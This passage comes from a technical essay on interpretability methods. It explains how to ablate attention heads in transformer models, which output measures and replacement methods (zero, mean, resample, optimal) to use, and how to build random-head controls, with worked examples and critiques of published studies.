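In the third case, the ablation helps the model. The log-probability barely changes because the right answer was already close to certain, while the logit difference rises by 1.83. The KL divergence is still positive because it measures any change in the output, including an improvement.

Accuracy can also make a small effect look large. If a model's answer depends on many components, removing a minor one may change it from right to wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such a component can appear solely responsible for the answer.

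A score can also miss the effect of an ablation when it starts near its floor (the lowest possible score) or its ceiling (the highest). GPT-2 small scores 0.0% on Huang's arithmetic task, so no ablation can lower its accuracy. It scores 99.5% on her copying task, where accuracy falls only if the damage is large enough to change an answer. Log-probability can show smaller losses on both tasks.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a case where this limit hid an important head. In the sentences about John and Mary, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which made "John" the right answer. They then restored one head's original output at a time and measured the effect on the probability of "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that push against the right name, so restoring either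 should make "Mary" less likely. But "Mary" now had an average probability of only 0.03, so it could not fall by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads produced a fall of 0.022 and went undetected, but they detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead.

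They repeated the test after replacing all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones. The original answer now started with a probability of about 0.0005, and they could not detect either head by measuring probability, but they still detected both with the logit difference. Researchers who ablate heads in an intact model face the same problem when the probability is close to 1. If the right answer already has a probability of 0.97, removing a head that lowers it can add at most 0.03.

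The measure can also affect which part of the input seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL completes factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". An earlier study had suggested that the model retrieves such facts at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at different positions and calculated the ratio of the total effect at the last subject token to the total effect at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping the subject for another, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. When they added random noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two measures disagreed about which tokens mattered more.

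Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. It works best when there is an obvious wrong answer to compare with, such as "John" in the example above. A change in either answer's logit can change the difference, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. Log-probability is more practical for tasks without an obvious wrong answer, such as Huang's copying task. Accuracy is still worth reporting in the final test, since it shows whether the model can still do the task.

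Researchers often express the logit difference after an ablation as a percentage of its original value. The result then depends on whether they average before or after calculating the percentage. For the John-and-Mary circuit, Miller and colleagues got much higher figures when they averaged the percentages for each prompt than when they averaged the logit differences first. Some prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. This can happen when the original difference is close to zero, since a rise from 0.01 to 2 gives 20,000%. Reporting the plain change in the logit difference avoids the problem.

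Using several measures is a useful check, but they can all be wrong together. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits from pretrained language models to test whether the circuit with the better score also reproduced the model's answers better on new prompts. The KL divergence gave the worse circuit the better score in 18.0% of pairs, the difference in probability did so in 17.6% and the logit difference in 16.4%. Across three ways of replacing the rest of the model, all three measures scored the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, although the circuits differed by five percentage points or more in only 144 of these. Some disagreement is expected, because Geng and colleagues judged behaviour by whether the answers matched, and a tiny change in probability can flip an answer. They also replaced everything outside each circuit, which disturbs a model far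 more than removing a few heads, so the measures may be more reliable in an ordinary head ablation.

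## Removing a head: where to intervene and what to put in its place

Researchers remove a head by overwriting one vector while the model runs. Overwriting the wrong vector removes something other than the head and rarely causes an error. The replacement determines which part of the head's contribution disappears. Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation, including the token positions, the replacement value, and whether all later components receive the altered output or only one of them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

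### Before or after the output projection

The place to intervene is the input to the layer's output projection, where the heads' results are concatenated into one vector and each head has its own slice. The projection then mixes the slices, so no part of its output belongs to a single head.

Take a layer with two heads, A and B, whose results are single numbers, and a residual stream with two channels. The output projection is then a 2-by-2 matrix. Suppose its top row, (1, 2), is A's slice and its bottom row, (3, −1), is B's. If A's result is 2 and B's is 1, the layer adds

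2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, −1) = (2, 4) + (3, −1) = (5, 3)

to the stream. A researcher who wants to remove A by zeroing "the first slice" gets different results in the two places.

| Intervention | Layer output | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3) | Nothing |
| Zero the first number before the projection | (3, −1) | (2, 4), which is all of A's contribution |
| Zero the first number after the projection | (0, 3) | (5, 0), of which 2 came from A and 3 from B |

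The faulty version removes more of B's contribution than of A's, and it leaves A's 4 in the second channel.

In GPT-2 small, the vectors before and after the projection both contain 768 numbers, so code that zeroes 64 of them runs without error in either place. After the projection, however, each number is a sum over all twelve heads plus a bias (a learned constant that belongs to no head), so zeroing 64 of them does not remove a single head. Huang found this error in existing, unaudited ablation code, which used a hook (a function that reads or changes a value while the model runs) on the output of the whole attention block instead of the input of the projection. The faulty and correct versions selected entirely different top-five heads.

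A change in the model's answers does not prove that the hook is in the right place, because the faulty version changes them too. These four checks do better:

- Compare the projection's input with and without the hook. Only the chosen head's slice should differ.
- Take the hook away and run the model again. The original output should return exactly.
- Subtract the block's output after zero ablation from its output before. The difference should equal the head's result multiplied by its own slice of the projection.
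- Replace the head's result with itself. Nothing should change.

Huang's code runs the first two checks automatically before each experiment. It also confirms that the faulty hook leaves the projection's input unchanged, which is how the first check would detect the fault.

### Which token positions to change

Researchers can replace a head's output at every token position or only at some. To support a claim about the head as a whole, they need to replace it everywhere. Replacing the output only at the last token, where the model gives its answer, can miss heads that act at earlier tokens. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head acts at the second "cat" but depends on another head that acts at "sat". If researchers ablated that other head only at the last position, it would look useless.

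The first position needs separate treatment if every prompt begins with the same special token. At that position, a head can attend only to that token, so its output is the same for every prompt and contains no information to remove. For this reason, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, left the first position unchanged even when they zeroed a head everywhere else. That position often acts as an attention sink, so changing the vector there could disturb later heads on every prompt. If the prompts start with ordinary words, the output at the first position varies, and researchers should replace it as they would at any other position.

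### Shared keys and values, and blocked attention

In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. Every head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention weights, as well as its own slice of the output projection, so ablation at the projection's input works as it does in GPT-2. Zeroing a value vector, however, would alter all four heads that share it. Researchers also need to say whether they are counting heads or sets of keys and values, because the model has 1,024 heads but only 256 sets.

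Some experiments keep a head but stop it from attending to certain tokens. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To block the first token, researchers set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, two and a half times what they were. If the model then does worse, the cause may be the missing token or the extra weight on the others. Setting the 0.6 to zero after the softmax avoids the extra weight, but the remaining weights then add up to only 0.4, which usually shrinks the head's output.

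Blocking a head's attention to particular tokens, such as the image tokens in Kadir and Sonntag's experiments, is a narrower test than ablation. It tests whether the model needs what the head collects from those tokens. If the effect is small, the tokens may still be important, because other heads may already have copied their information to positions the head can still attend to.

### Four replacements

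Let h(x) be a head's output on input x at some position, and let D be the reference distribution, the set of inputs from which researchers take replacement values. M(x) is the intact model's prediction, and M(x; a) is its prediction when the vector a replaces the head's output.

| Method | What replaces h(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | μ = E[h(x′)], the average over inputs x′ from D |
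| Resample ablation | h(x′) for one input x′ drawn from D independently of x |
| Optimal ablation | a* = the vector a that minimises E[KL(M(x) ‖ M(x; a))] over inputs x from D |

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, starts from the average and adjusts it by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the intact model's. They adjust the 64 numbers that enter the projection, because optimising the 768-number output directly could change parts of the residual stream that the head can never reach. For the other methods, replacing the values before or after the projection is equivalent, because averaging a head's results and then multiplying by its slice of the projection gives the same vector as multiplying first.

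In all four methods, the replacement contains no information about the particular input x. Other methods remove only some of that information. Counterfactual ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an edited copy of the prompt, such as one with different names, and some researchers add random noise to the original value.

To see how the methods differ, split the head's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the input:

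h(x) = μ + d(x), where the average of d(x) over D is zero

Mean ablation removes d(x) and keeps μ. Zero ablation removes both. Resample ablation keeps μ but swaps d(x) for the deviation from another input.

For example, a head might add (10, 1) to the stream when the subject of a sentence is plural and (10, −1) when it is singular. If D has equal numbers of each, the average is (10, 0). The 10 is the same for every sentence, so it carries no information about which verb form to choose, but later layers always received it during training and may not work properly without it. Mean ablation removes only the difference between singular and plural, while zero ablation also removes the 10.

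The average squared distance between the original output and its replacement is

- E‖d‖² for mean ablation, or 1 in the example;
- 2E‖d‖² for resample ablation, or 2 in the example;
- ‖μ‖² + E‖d‖² for zero ablation, or 101 in the example.

When a head's mean output is large compared with its deviations from that mean, zero ablation disturbs the model much more than other ablations do. It can also change the norm of the residual stream, which changes how later layers rescale the stream before using it.

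Huang used zero ablation throughout and lists mean ablation as a check she did not run. Part of the 0.412-nat effect of zeroing her five heads may therefore come from removing constant average outputs that have nothing to do with copying. Her random-head controls reduce this worry because she zeroed those heads too, but they would not remove it if the five target heads had unusually large average outputs.

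Zero is a fairer stand-in for "no information" if the model learned to treat it that way. Li and Janson give the example of dropout, a training method that sets random components to zero so that the network learns to work without them. But they also point out that such training encourages many components to share the same work, which makes any one of them harder to find by ablation.

### The replacement is part of the question

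Some claims require removing the constant part of a head's output. In the John-and-Mary sentences, the model has to predict that a name comes next and then select the right one. A name comes next in every sentence in the set, so a head that only helps predict that some name will follow gives much the same output each time. Mean ablation over these sentences would hardly change that output, while zero ablation would remove it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that leads the model to output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that step as given.

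One demonstration uses a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because a compiler built it from a written program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries the input to the model's only active attention head, which uses only the characters' positions from it, and these are the same for every input. Resample ablation therefore leaves the information intact and makes the connection look unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential.

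An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model. All three used resample ablation or an approximation to it, while the list of correct connections assumed zero ablation. None recovered the full list. When Miller and colleagues corrected the list to match resample ablation and had every method score individual connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

### Mean ablation step by step

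Wang and colleagues' study of the John-and-Mary sentences, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), is a well-known example of mean ablation. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the procedure works like this:

1. Write the reference prompts. Wang and colleagues kept the 15 sentence templates of the task but filled them with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so nothing marks either of the first two as the right completion. The sentence still calls for a name.
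2. Run the intact model on the reference prompts and store each head's result at every token position.
3. Average the stored results separately for each position. Wang and colleagues used around seven reference prompts per template.
4. Run the model on a test prompt. At each position under test, put the head's average for that position in place of its actual result.

Wang and colleagues ablated the parts of the model outside their circuit. To test whether target heads matter, researchers ablate those heads in the same way and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

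Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more reference prompts. With few prompts, the average still contains traces of the particular names in them. If the prompts are independent, the error in an average over n of them is about 1/√n of a single prompt's typical deviation from the true average, which is 38% for seven prompts and 10% for 100. Resample ablation is the case n = 1. Consistent with this, Miller and colleagues measured lower scores for the circuit when they replaced the other heads' outputs with resampled values instead of averages. The difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole outputs, not individual connections.

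Averaging by position makes sense only if a position plays the same role in every prompt. If the ninth token is a name in some prompts and a preposition in others, the average mixes two kinds of output and may resemble neither. Prompts of different lengths cause another problem, which Li and Janson noticed in their own data. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there is the head's output on that prompt, and ablating the head on that prompt changes nothing at its final token.

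Li and Janson solved this by finding the length of the shortest prompt and using a single average for all positions from there on. The pooled average no longer identifies any one prompt, but it mixes later tokens that play different roles. Writing all prompts to the same length and pattern avoids the problem but tests a narrower range of text.

### When the average misleads

A reference average can contain the answer. Suppose a head decides whether the model says "yes" or "no" to a question. It adds 2 to the logit difference between "yes" and "no" when the right answer is "yes", and −2 when it is "no". If 90% of the reference prompts have the answer "yes", the average is

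0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6

On a "yes" prompt, mean ablation lowers the head's support for the right answer from 2 to 1.6, a loss of 0.4. On a "no" prompt, it makes the head push towards the wrong answer by 1.6, a loss of 3.6. If the test prompts have the same mix of answers as the reference set, the average loss is 0.72. If the reference set had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the head's average output would be zero and the loss would be 2 on every prompt.

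Accuracy is even more misleading here. If no other part of the model distinguishes the two answers, the ablated model always outputs "yes" and scores 90%, so removing a head that supplied the entire answer would lower accuracy by only ten points.

Reporting the effect separately for each answer exposes the error, because the difference between losses of 0.4 and 3.6 is easy to see. Another check is to mean-ablate every head in the model at once. The model can then use only the current token and the averages, so it should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the averages probably contain information about the answer, unless the last token of the prompt does.

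Balancing the answers solves this problem but can create another. The head always outputs 2 or −2, so the balanced average is zero, a value the head never produces. This does no harm if later layers simply add the head's output to the score. But suppose a later neuron is active whenever the head's output is above 1 or below −1, and the model answers yes or no only when that neuron is active. Replacing the output with the average leaves the neuron inactive, and the model may reply with some other word. Its accuracy would then fall to 0%, although a model that had only lost the answer could still guess and score 50%. Resample ablation would insert 2 or −2 at random, which would keep the neuron active and produce the expected 50%.

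Li and Janson state that the average is the best constant to insert if later computation is linear in the head's output and the measure is squared error. Transformers are far from linear, so the average can be an arbitrarily bad choice. Researchers can check for this problem by plotting a head's outputs along the one or two directions in which they vary most, and should repeat the test with resample ablation if the outputs form separate clusters and the average lies in the gap between them.

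### Missing information and misleading information

A replacement can damage a model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used. Spoofing gives those layers false information, so they may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training, such as one head indicating a singular subject and another a plural one. A researcher who asks whether the model needs a head wants to measure only deletion.

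Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that receives one of two inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If an ablation removes the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5. If the ablation instead substitutes the component's value from the other input, the classifier predicts the wrong label as confidently as it would have predicted the right one. Suppose the intact classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.99. The KL divergence is then 0.64 nats in the first case and 4.50 nats in the second, although the classifier has no information about the true input in either case.

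Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. It inserts the fixed vector that gives the lowest average loss. If the search finds that vector, the average loss cannot be larger than under zero, mean or resample ablation on the same inputs. Zero and mean ablation also insert a fixed vector, so they cannot do better than the best one. Resample ablation inserts a random vector that is independent of the input, so its loss is an average over many vectors, none of which does better than the best one. Since none of these replacements contains information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

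The comparison of methods uses the John-and-Mary sentences, with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs ablated in turn. The loss is the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions. The counterfactual method uses copies of the prompts with the names replaced by random ones.

| Method | Average loss | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
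|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute to spoofing about two thirds of the damage that mean ablation does to a typical component, and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The last column matters more for choosing target heads because it compares how the methods rank the components. Mean and resample ablation agree fairly well with the counterfactual method, but zero ablation agrees much less. Taking the averages from prompts with random names instead of the task's own prompts made little difference (an average loss of 0.0412).

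The ablation method also affects how good a known circuit looks. Li and Janson searched automatically for circuits of the same size as Wang and colleagues' hand-built one. When they used mean, resample or counterfactual ablation for the rest of the model, they found circuits with 84% to 85% less loss. With optimal ablation, a newer method, the best alternative had only 29% less loss, so the hand-built circuit looked close to the best possible.

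These comparisons do not show that optimal ablation is the correct measure. The search selects the vector that helps the model most, and Li and Janson acknowledge that this vector may activate a mechanism the model did not previously use for the task. With the unbalanced yes-or-no prompts above, the search would also favour a vector that pushes the model towards "yes", since that answer is usually right. Li and Janson also note that some spoofing may remain if every possible vector gives later layers specific information. The best vector for a head also depends on which other heads are missing, so each set of heads needs its own search, and a control with 1,000 random sets would need 1,000 searches.

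Counterfactual ablation takes less compute and disturbs the model less than the older methods, because the edited prompt shares most of its tokens with the original. But someone has to design the edit for each task, and some tasks have no obvious edit. The edited prompt may also keep information that helps the model answer.

### A conclusion that depended on the method

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether language models copy rare and common words with different circuits. They used five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and the model had to supply the target. They searched for circuits three times on words from each of four frequency bands and three times on a mixture.

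The circuits consisted of connections between components, and circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated searches within one band. To test whether this difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five kinds of circuit shared. They added the connections found for one band only, ablated everything else, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Specialised connections should have raised accuracy more on their own band. The table gives this extra benefit in percentage points.

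| Model | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The benefit was statistically significant in all five models with resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028) but in none with mean ablation (p ≥ 0.093), and it almost vanished with zero ablation. A researcher who had used only resample ablation would have reported weak specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resample ablation itself produced the small benefit.

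The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Zero ablation of most connections reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to below 0.4%, which leaves almost no room for a difference between bands. In the same models, the extra benefit was larger under mean ablation than under resample ablation. It was not significant under mean ablation because the results varied more, so the test does not rule out a benefit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added a fifth band of very rare words, the benefit under mean ablation was positive in all three repetitions for every model, with p = 0.041 in two of the models. They treat these p-values as exploratory because the observations are not independent.

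The main finding, that connections appearing in only one band's circuit mostly do general work, is more secure because both ablation methods support it. These connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own under resample ablation, and 66% to 96% as much under mean ablation.

### Zero ablation in recent studies

Zero ablation is still common, perhaps because it needs no reference prompts. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) zeroed increasing numbers of heads, up to half of those in the model, and compared two kinds of target head with five random selections at each size. When so many heads are zeroed, most of the damage could come from losing the constant part of their outputs, whether the heads are targeted or random.

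In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used zero ablation to test heads that became part of a model's circuits only after training on step-by-step reasoning. They zeroed about five to ten of these "reasoning heads" in each of two models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, and the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both scores rose, from 40.0% to 53.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 43.3% to 46.6% on the 2025 AIME.

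Park and colleagues suggest that some of the new heads confuse the larger model. But a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the changes on the 2024 test mean that the small model solved one fewer problem and the large one solved four more. The models also generated text with some random sampling, so scores vary from run to run even without ablation.

The largest drop came when Park and colleagues zeroed a comparison set of heads, taken from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's circuits for trivia questions. The model's score fell to zero on all four tests they used, including GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which even guesses earn some points. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers, so the result is weak evidence about its reasoning. Zero ablation cannot show whether the model lost information about the questions or only a constant that it needs for any text. Repeating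 the test with the heads' average outputs in place of zeros would help distinguish these possibilities.

A head's average output is harder to define for generated text, because the hundredth token of one solution doesn't generally correspond to the hundredth token of another. Researchers can average each head's output over all positions in a large sample of ordinary solutions. This preserves the head's constant contribution, but not any part of its output that depends on position.

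### Choosing a method and reporting a second

Most claims about attention heads concern particular information, such as which name occurred twice. Mean ablation is a good default for testing these claims, using reference prompts that match the test prompts in everything except that information. Zero ablation fits the broader claim that the model needs everything a head adds, including its constant part. Resample ablation is better when a head's outputs form separate clusters, and researchers should then average over several replacements for each test prompt. Optimal ablation is worth the extra computation for finding the least damage that removing one fixed set of heads could do.

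Researchers should choose their main method before seeing the results, then repeat the whole test with a second method, using the same target heads, test prompts and random sets. If the main method is mean ablation, resample ablation is a useful second one because it keeps each head's output realistic. If the target heads do more damage than random heads under both, the finding does not depend on an unrealistic average. If they do so only under resample ablation, misleading information in the substituted outputs is a likely cause. If the second method is zero ablation and only it produces an effect, the model probably relies on the heads' constant output, and researchers should say so when they report the finding.

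A reader can repeat the experiment only if the report states where in the code the intervention took place, which token positions it changed, how many reference prompts there were, and how those prompts differed from the test prompts. The report should give the results of both methods even if they disagree.

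## Building the random-head control

A random-head control tests whether removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers would hurt performance as much as removing the target heads. The random sets need the same test examples, replacement method, token positions and measure as the target set. Otherwise, a gap between the two could come from something other than the heads, such as easier examples for one set.

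### What to match

Researchers choose how closely the random heads should resemble the target heads. Each property they match removes one more explanation for the target effect.

| Property matched | How to draw the random heads | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Number | As many heads as in the target set | Removing this many heads does this much harm |
| Layer | As many from each layer as in the target set | Removing heads from these layers does this much harm |
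| Output size | Heads whose outputs change by a similar amount under ablation | Removing vectors this large does this much harm |
| Attention | Heads that attend about as much to the tokens named in the claim | Removing any heads that attend to these tokens does this much harm |

The number always has to match, because harm rarely grows in proportion to the number of heads.

The layer matters because removing a head in the first layer can disturb every later layer, while removing one in the last layer can affect only the little computation that remains. If the target heads sit in early layers and the random heads come from the whole model, removing the target heads may do more harm simply because they come earlier. A layer-matched control avoids this by drawing as many random heads from each layer as there are target heads in it. Suppose GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads in each layer, has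 two target heads in layer 5 and one each in layers 6, 7 and 8. Every random set then has two heads from layer 5 and one each from layers 6, 7 and 8, which allows 66 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 114,048 different sets.

Researchers also have to decide whether a random set may include target heads. Excluding them is the more natural way to test whether other heads would do as much harm. Including them makes it slightly harder to show that the target heads do more harm than a random set, if the target heads matter, but the p-value described below strictly assumes that they can be included. The choice hardly matters in a large model. With eight target heads among 1,024, a random set of eight contains an average of 8 × 8 / 1,024 = 0.06 target heads. With six target heads among 16, a random set of six contains an average of 2.25.

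Layer matching becomes difficult when the target set is large. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) searched a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 48 layers of 40 heads, for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of a long solution. To score a head, they averaged its attention weights over the tokens of each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. The head's score was the kurtosis of these figures, which is high when a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest. Scores from two halves of the problems had a correlation of 0.67, so largely the same heads scored highly in both.

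The 16 heads with the highest scores tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. Randomly selected heads had an average correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement is common to heads in general.

Bogdan and colleagues then ablated 128, 256 or 512 heads, up to 27% of the model's total, and had the model attempt 32 mathematics problems 16 times each. Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did.

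Receiver heads are more common in this model's late layers, so the comparison needs layer matching. The 512 heads average nearly 11 per layer, but if one late layer contained 25 of them, only 15 of its 40 heads would remain for the control, of the 25 needed. If a layer contained 18 target heads, any two random sets of 18 drawn from the other 22 would share at least 14 heads, so repeated draws would be too alike to show how much the effect of random heads varies. Researchers can test a smaller target set instead, or take the missing heads from neighbouring layers and report how many they moved.

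### When random heads come from other layers

A control without layer matching can also make important heads look unimportant. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested Geneformer, a transformer that takes a cell's genes as input instead of words. Researchers often treat its attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones.

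The test used data from experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time. For each of 280 suppressed genes, Kendiukhov used the model's attention weights to predict which other genes would change in activity. He scored the predictions by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The intact model scored 0.704, and the table shows how far the AUROC fell after each ablation.

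| Heads removed | Fall for "regulatory" heads | Fall for random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Kendiukhov concludes from the result for 20 heads that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones. But the result for 50 heads points the other way, and removing 50 random heads did far less harm than removing 20. This reversal is unsurprising if each figure comes from a single random set. The drop in score after removing 20 random heads has a p-value below 10⁻⁸, but that p-value comes from comparing the scores of the 280 genes before and after the ablation. It shows that removing this particular set reliably lowers the score, but not whether removing another set of 20 would.

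Some of the ablations may also have been unable to change the score because they came after the point where it was computed. Kendiukhov names layer 13 of 18 as the primary layer for computing the score, and the intact model scores 0.704 there. The paper does not state that the ablation scores come from the same layer, but the results suggest it. Zeroing every head in layer 14 changed the score by 0.0000, as did zeroing the MLP in layer 15 and the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 together. The attention weights in layer 13 depend only on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so none of these interventions could have changed them.

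Kendiukhov confirmed that the interventions altered the model's internal vectors, and interpreted the unchanged score as a sign of redundancy. But the results of this check fit the other explanation better. Of the six interventions checked, zeroing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 altered the vectors most but left the score unchanged to four decimal places, while zeroing the MLP in layer 8 altered them least but lowered the score by 0.005. If other parts of the model were compensating for the loss, the score would probably still have shifted slightly.

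If the score comes from layer 13, the comparison between regulatory and random heads is unfair. The layers that best match the regulatory database are mostly late ones, so many of the highest-ranked heads are probably after layer 13, where removing them cannot affect the score. Random heads are drawn from the whole model, so about 70% of them would be in earlier layers, where removing them can change the score. A fairer test would draw the random heads from the same layers as the regulatory ones and measure the effect on the model's final output.

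### Inactive heads and overmatching

Even a layer-matched control is too easy to beat if many of the available heads do almost nothing, like those that attend mainly to an attention sink.

Suppose a layer has 100 heads, of which 60 are inactive. Removing any of the other 40 raises the loss by 0.05 nats, and these increases add up. A researcher picks five active heads, and removing them raises the loss by 0.25 nats. Five random heads include only two active ones on average, so removing them raises the loss by an average of 0.10 nats. The chance that all five random heads are active is 0.9%, so the researcher's heads would seem to pass a strict test, although they are no different from the other 35 active heads. If the researcher had drawn the random sets from active heads only, removing any set would have raised the loss by 0.25 nats.

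Researchers can control for output size by matching each target head with heads in the same layer whose outputs change by a similar amount when ablated. This change is the head's whole output in zero ablation and the output's deviation from its average in mean ablation. In GPT-2 small, each target head may have only one or two suitable matches. Researchers can instead keep the layer-matched sets and plot each set's effect against the total size of the change. If sets with changes as large as the target set's do much less harm, size does not explain the target set's effect.

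Matching control heads too closely to the target heads can remove the effect researchers want to measure. Suppose a model has ten induction heads and the target set contains five of them. If the control heads have to attend equally strongly to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, they will be the other five induction heads. Removing either set might raise the loss by 0.4 nats, and the researcher would find no difference even though both sets matter. This control would suit a narrower claim, such as that the five target heads copy better than other heads with the same attention pattern.

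Matching heads by output size can cause the same problem. An induction head has little to copy in text without repetition and may add much larger vectors when the text repeats. If researchers measure size on the task's own prompts, they may reject most heads that don't do the task and keep those that do. If they measure it on ordinary text, a head that is inactive on that text may count as a match for an induction head, which again makes the control too easy to beat.

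For most claims, the main control should ablate random heads that match the target heads in number and layer. A second control can also match the size of the heads' outputs, measured on the task's prompts. If ablating the target heads still hurts performance more, the size of their outputs is not the reason. If the difference disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the target heads may produce large outputs precisely when they are doing the task.

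### How many random sets

Let B be the number of random sets, and let b be the number that do at least as much harm as the target set. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The 1 added to both b and B counts the target set itself. If the target set were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 sets, so it would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of ranking first and a 3/(B + 1) chance of ranking in the top three. Ties count towards b, which matters for measures such as accuracy, where many sets may have exactly the same effect. The simpler formula b/B gives p = 0 when no random set matches the target, but a limited number of draws can't show that no such set exists.

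With B random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), however large the target effect. For 20 sets, this is 1/21 = 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The last column of the table assumes that 4% of all possible random sets would do at least as much harm as the target heads.

| Random sets | Smallest possible p | Chance that no random set matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 88% |
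| 5 | 0.17 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | practically zero |

If one random set in 25 does as well as the target heads, a researcher who draws only five sets would usually find that the target heads beat all five, and might call them exceptional. With 200 sets, at least one would almost certainly do as well as the target heads.

Researchers who test several target sets need more random sets. A simple correction for 12 tests divides the threshold by 12, to 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random sets. Researchers should also fix the number of random sets in advance, because stopping as soon as the p-value looks good makes a false positive more likely.

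For a short task, 1,000 random sets is reasonable because each needs only one pass over the test examples. Long generated answers make this impractical. Bogdan and colleagues used 512 solutions of up to 16,384 tokens for each set of heads, so testing 20 random sets at each of the three sizes would take about 30,000 solutions. Researchers can save computation by testing one size of target set instead of three, or by using a measure that takes less compute, such as the log-probability of a fixed correct solution. A control with few draws is better than none, provided researchers report the number of draws and don't treat a larger effect than three random sets as strong evidence.

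The p-value accounts for chance in the draw of heads but not in the choice of test examples. If the target effect is 0.30 nats and the largest random effect is 0.28, a different sample of examples might reverse their order. To check, researchers can resample the test examples and recalculate the ranking each time. They should use the same resample for every set of heads, so that an unusually hard example affects all of them.

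### The spread of single draws

A study of a particle-physics classifier shows how much the number of draws and the choice of summary matter. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer, with four heads in each of four layers, to identify whether a jet (a spray of particles from a collision) came from a top quark. They zeroed each head in turn and kept the six whose removal most reduced the model's confidence on top-quark jets.

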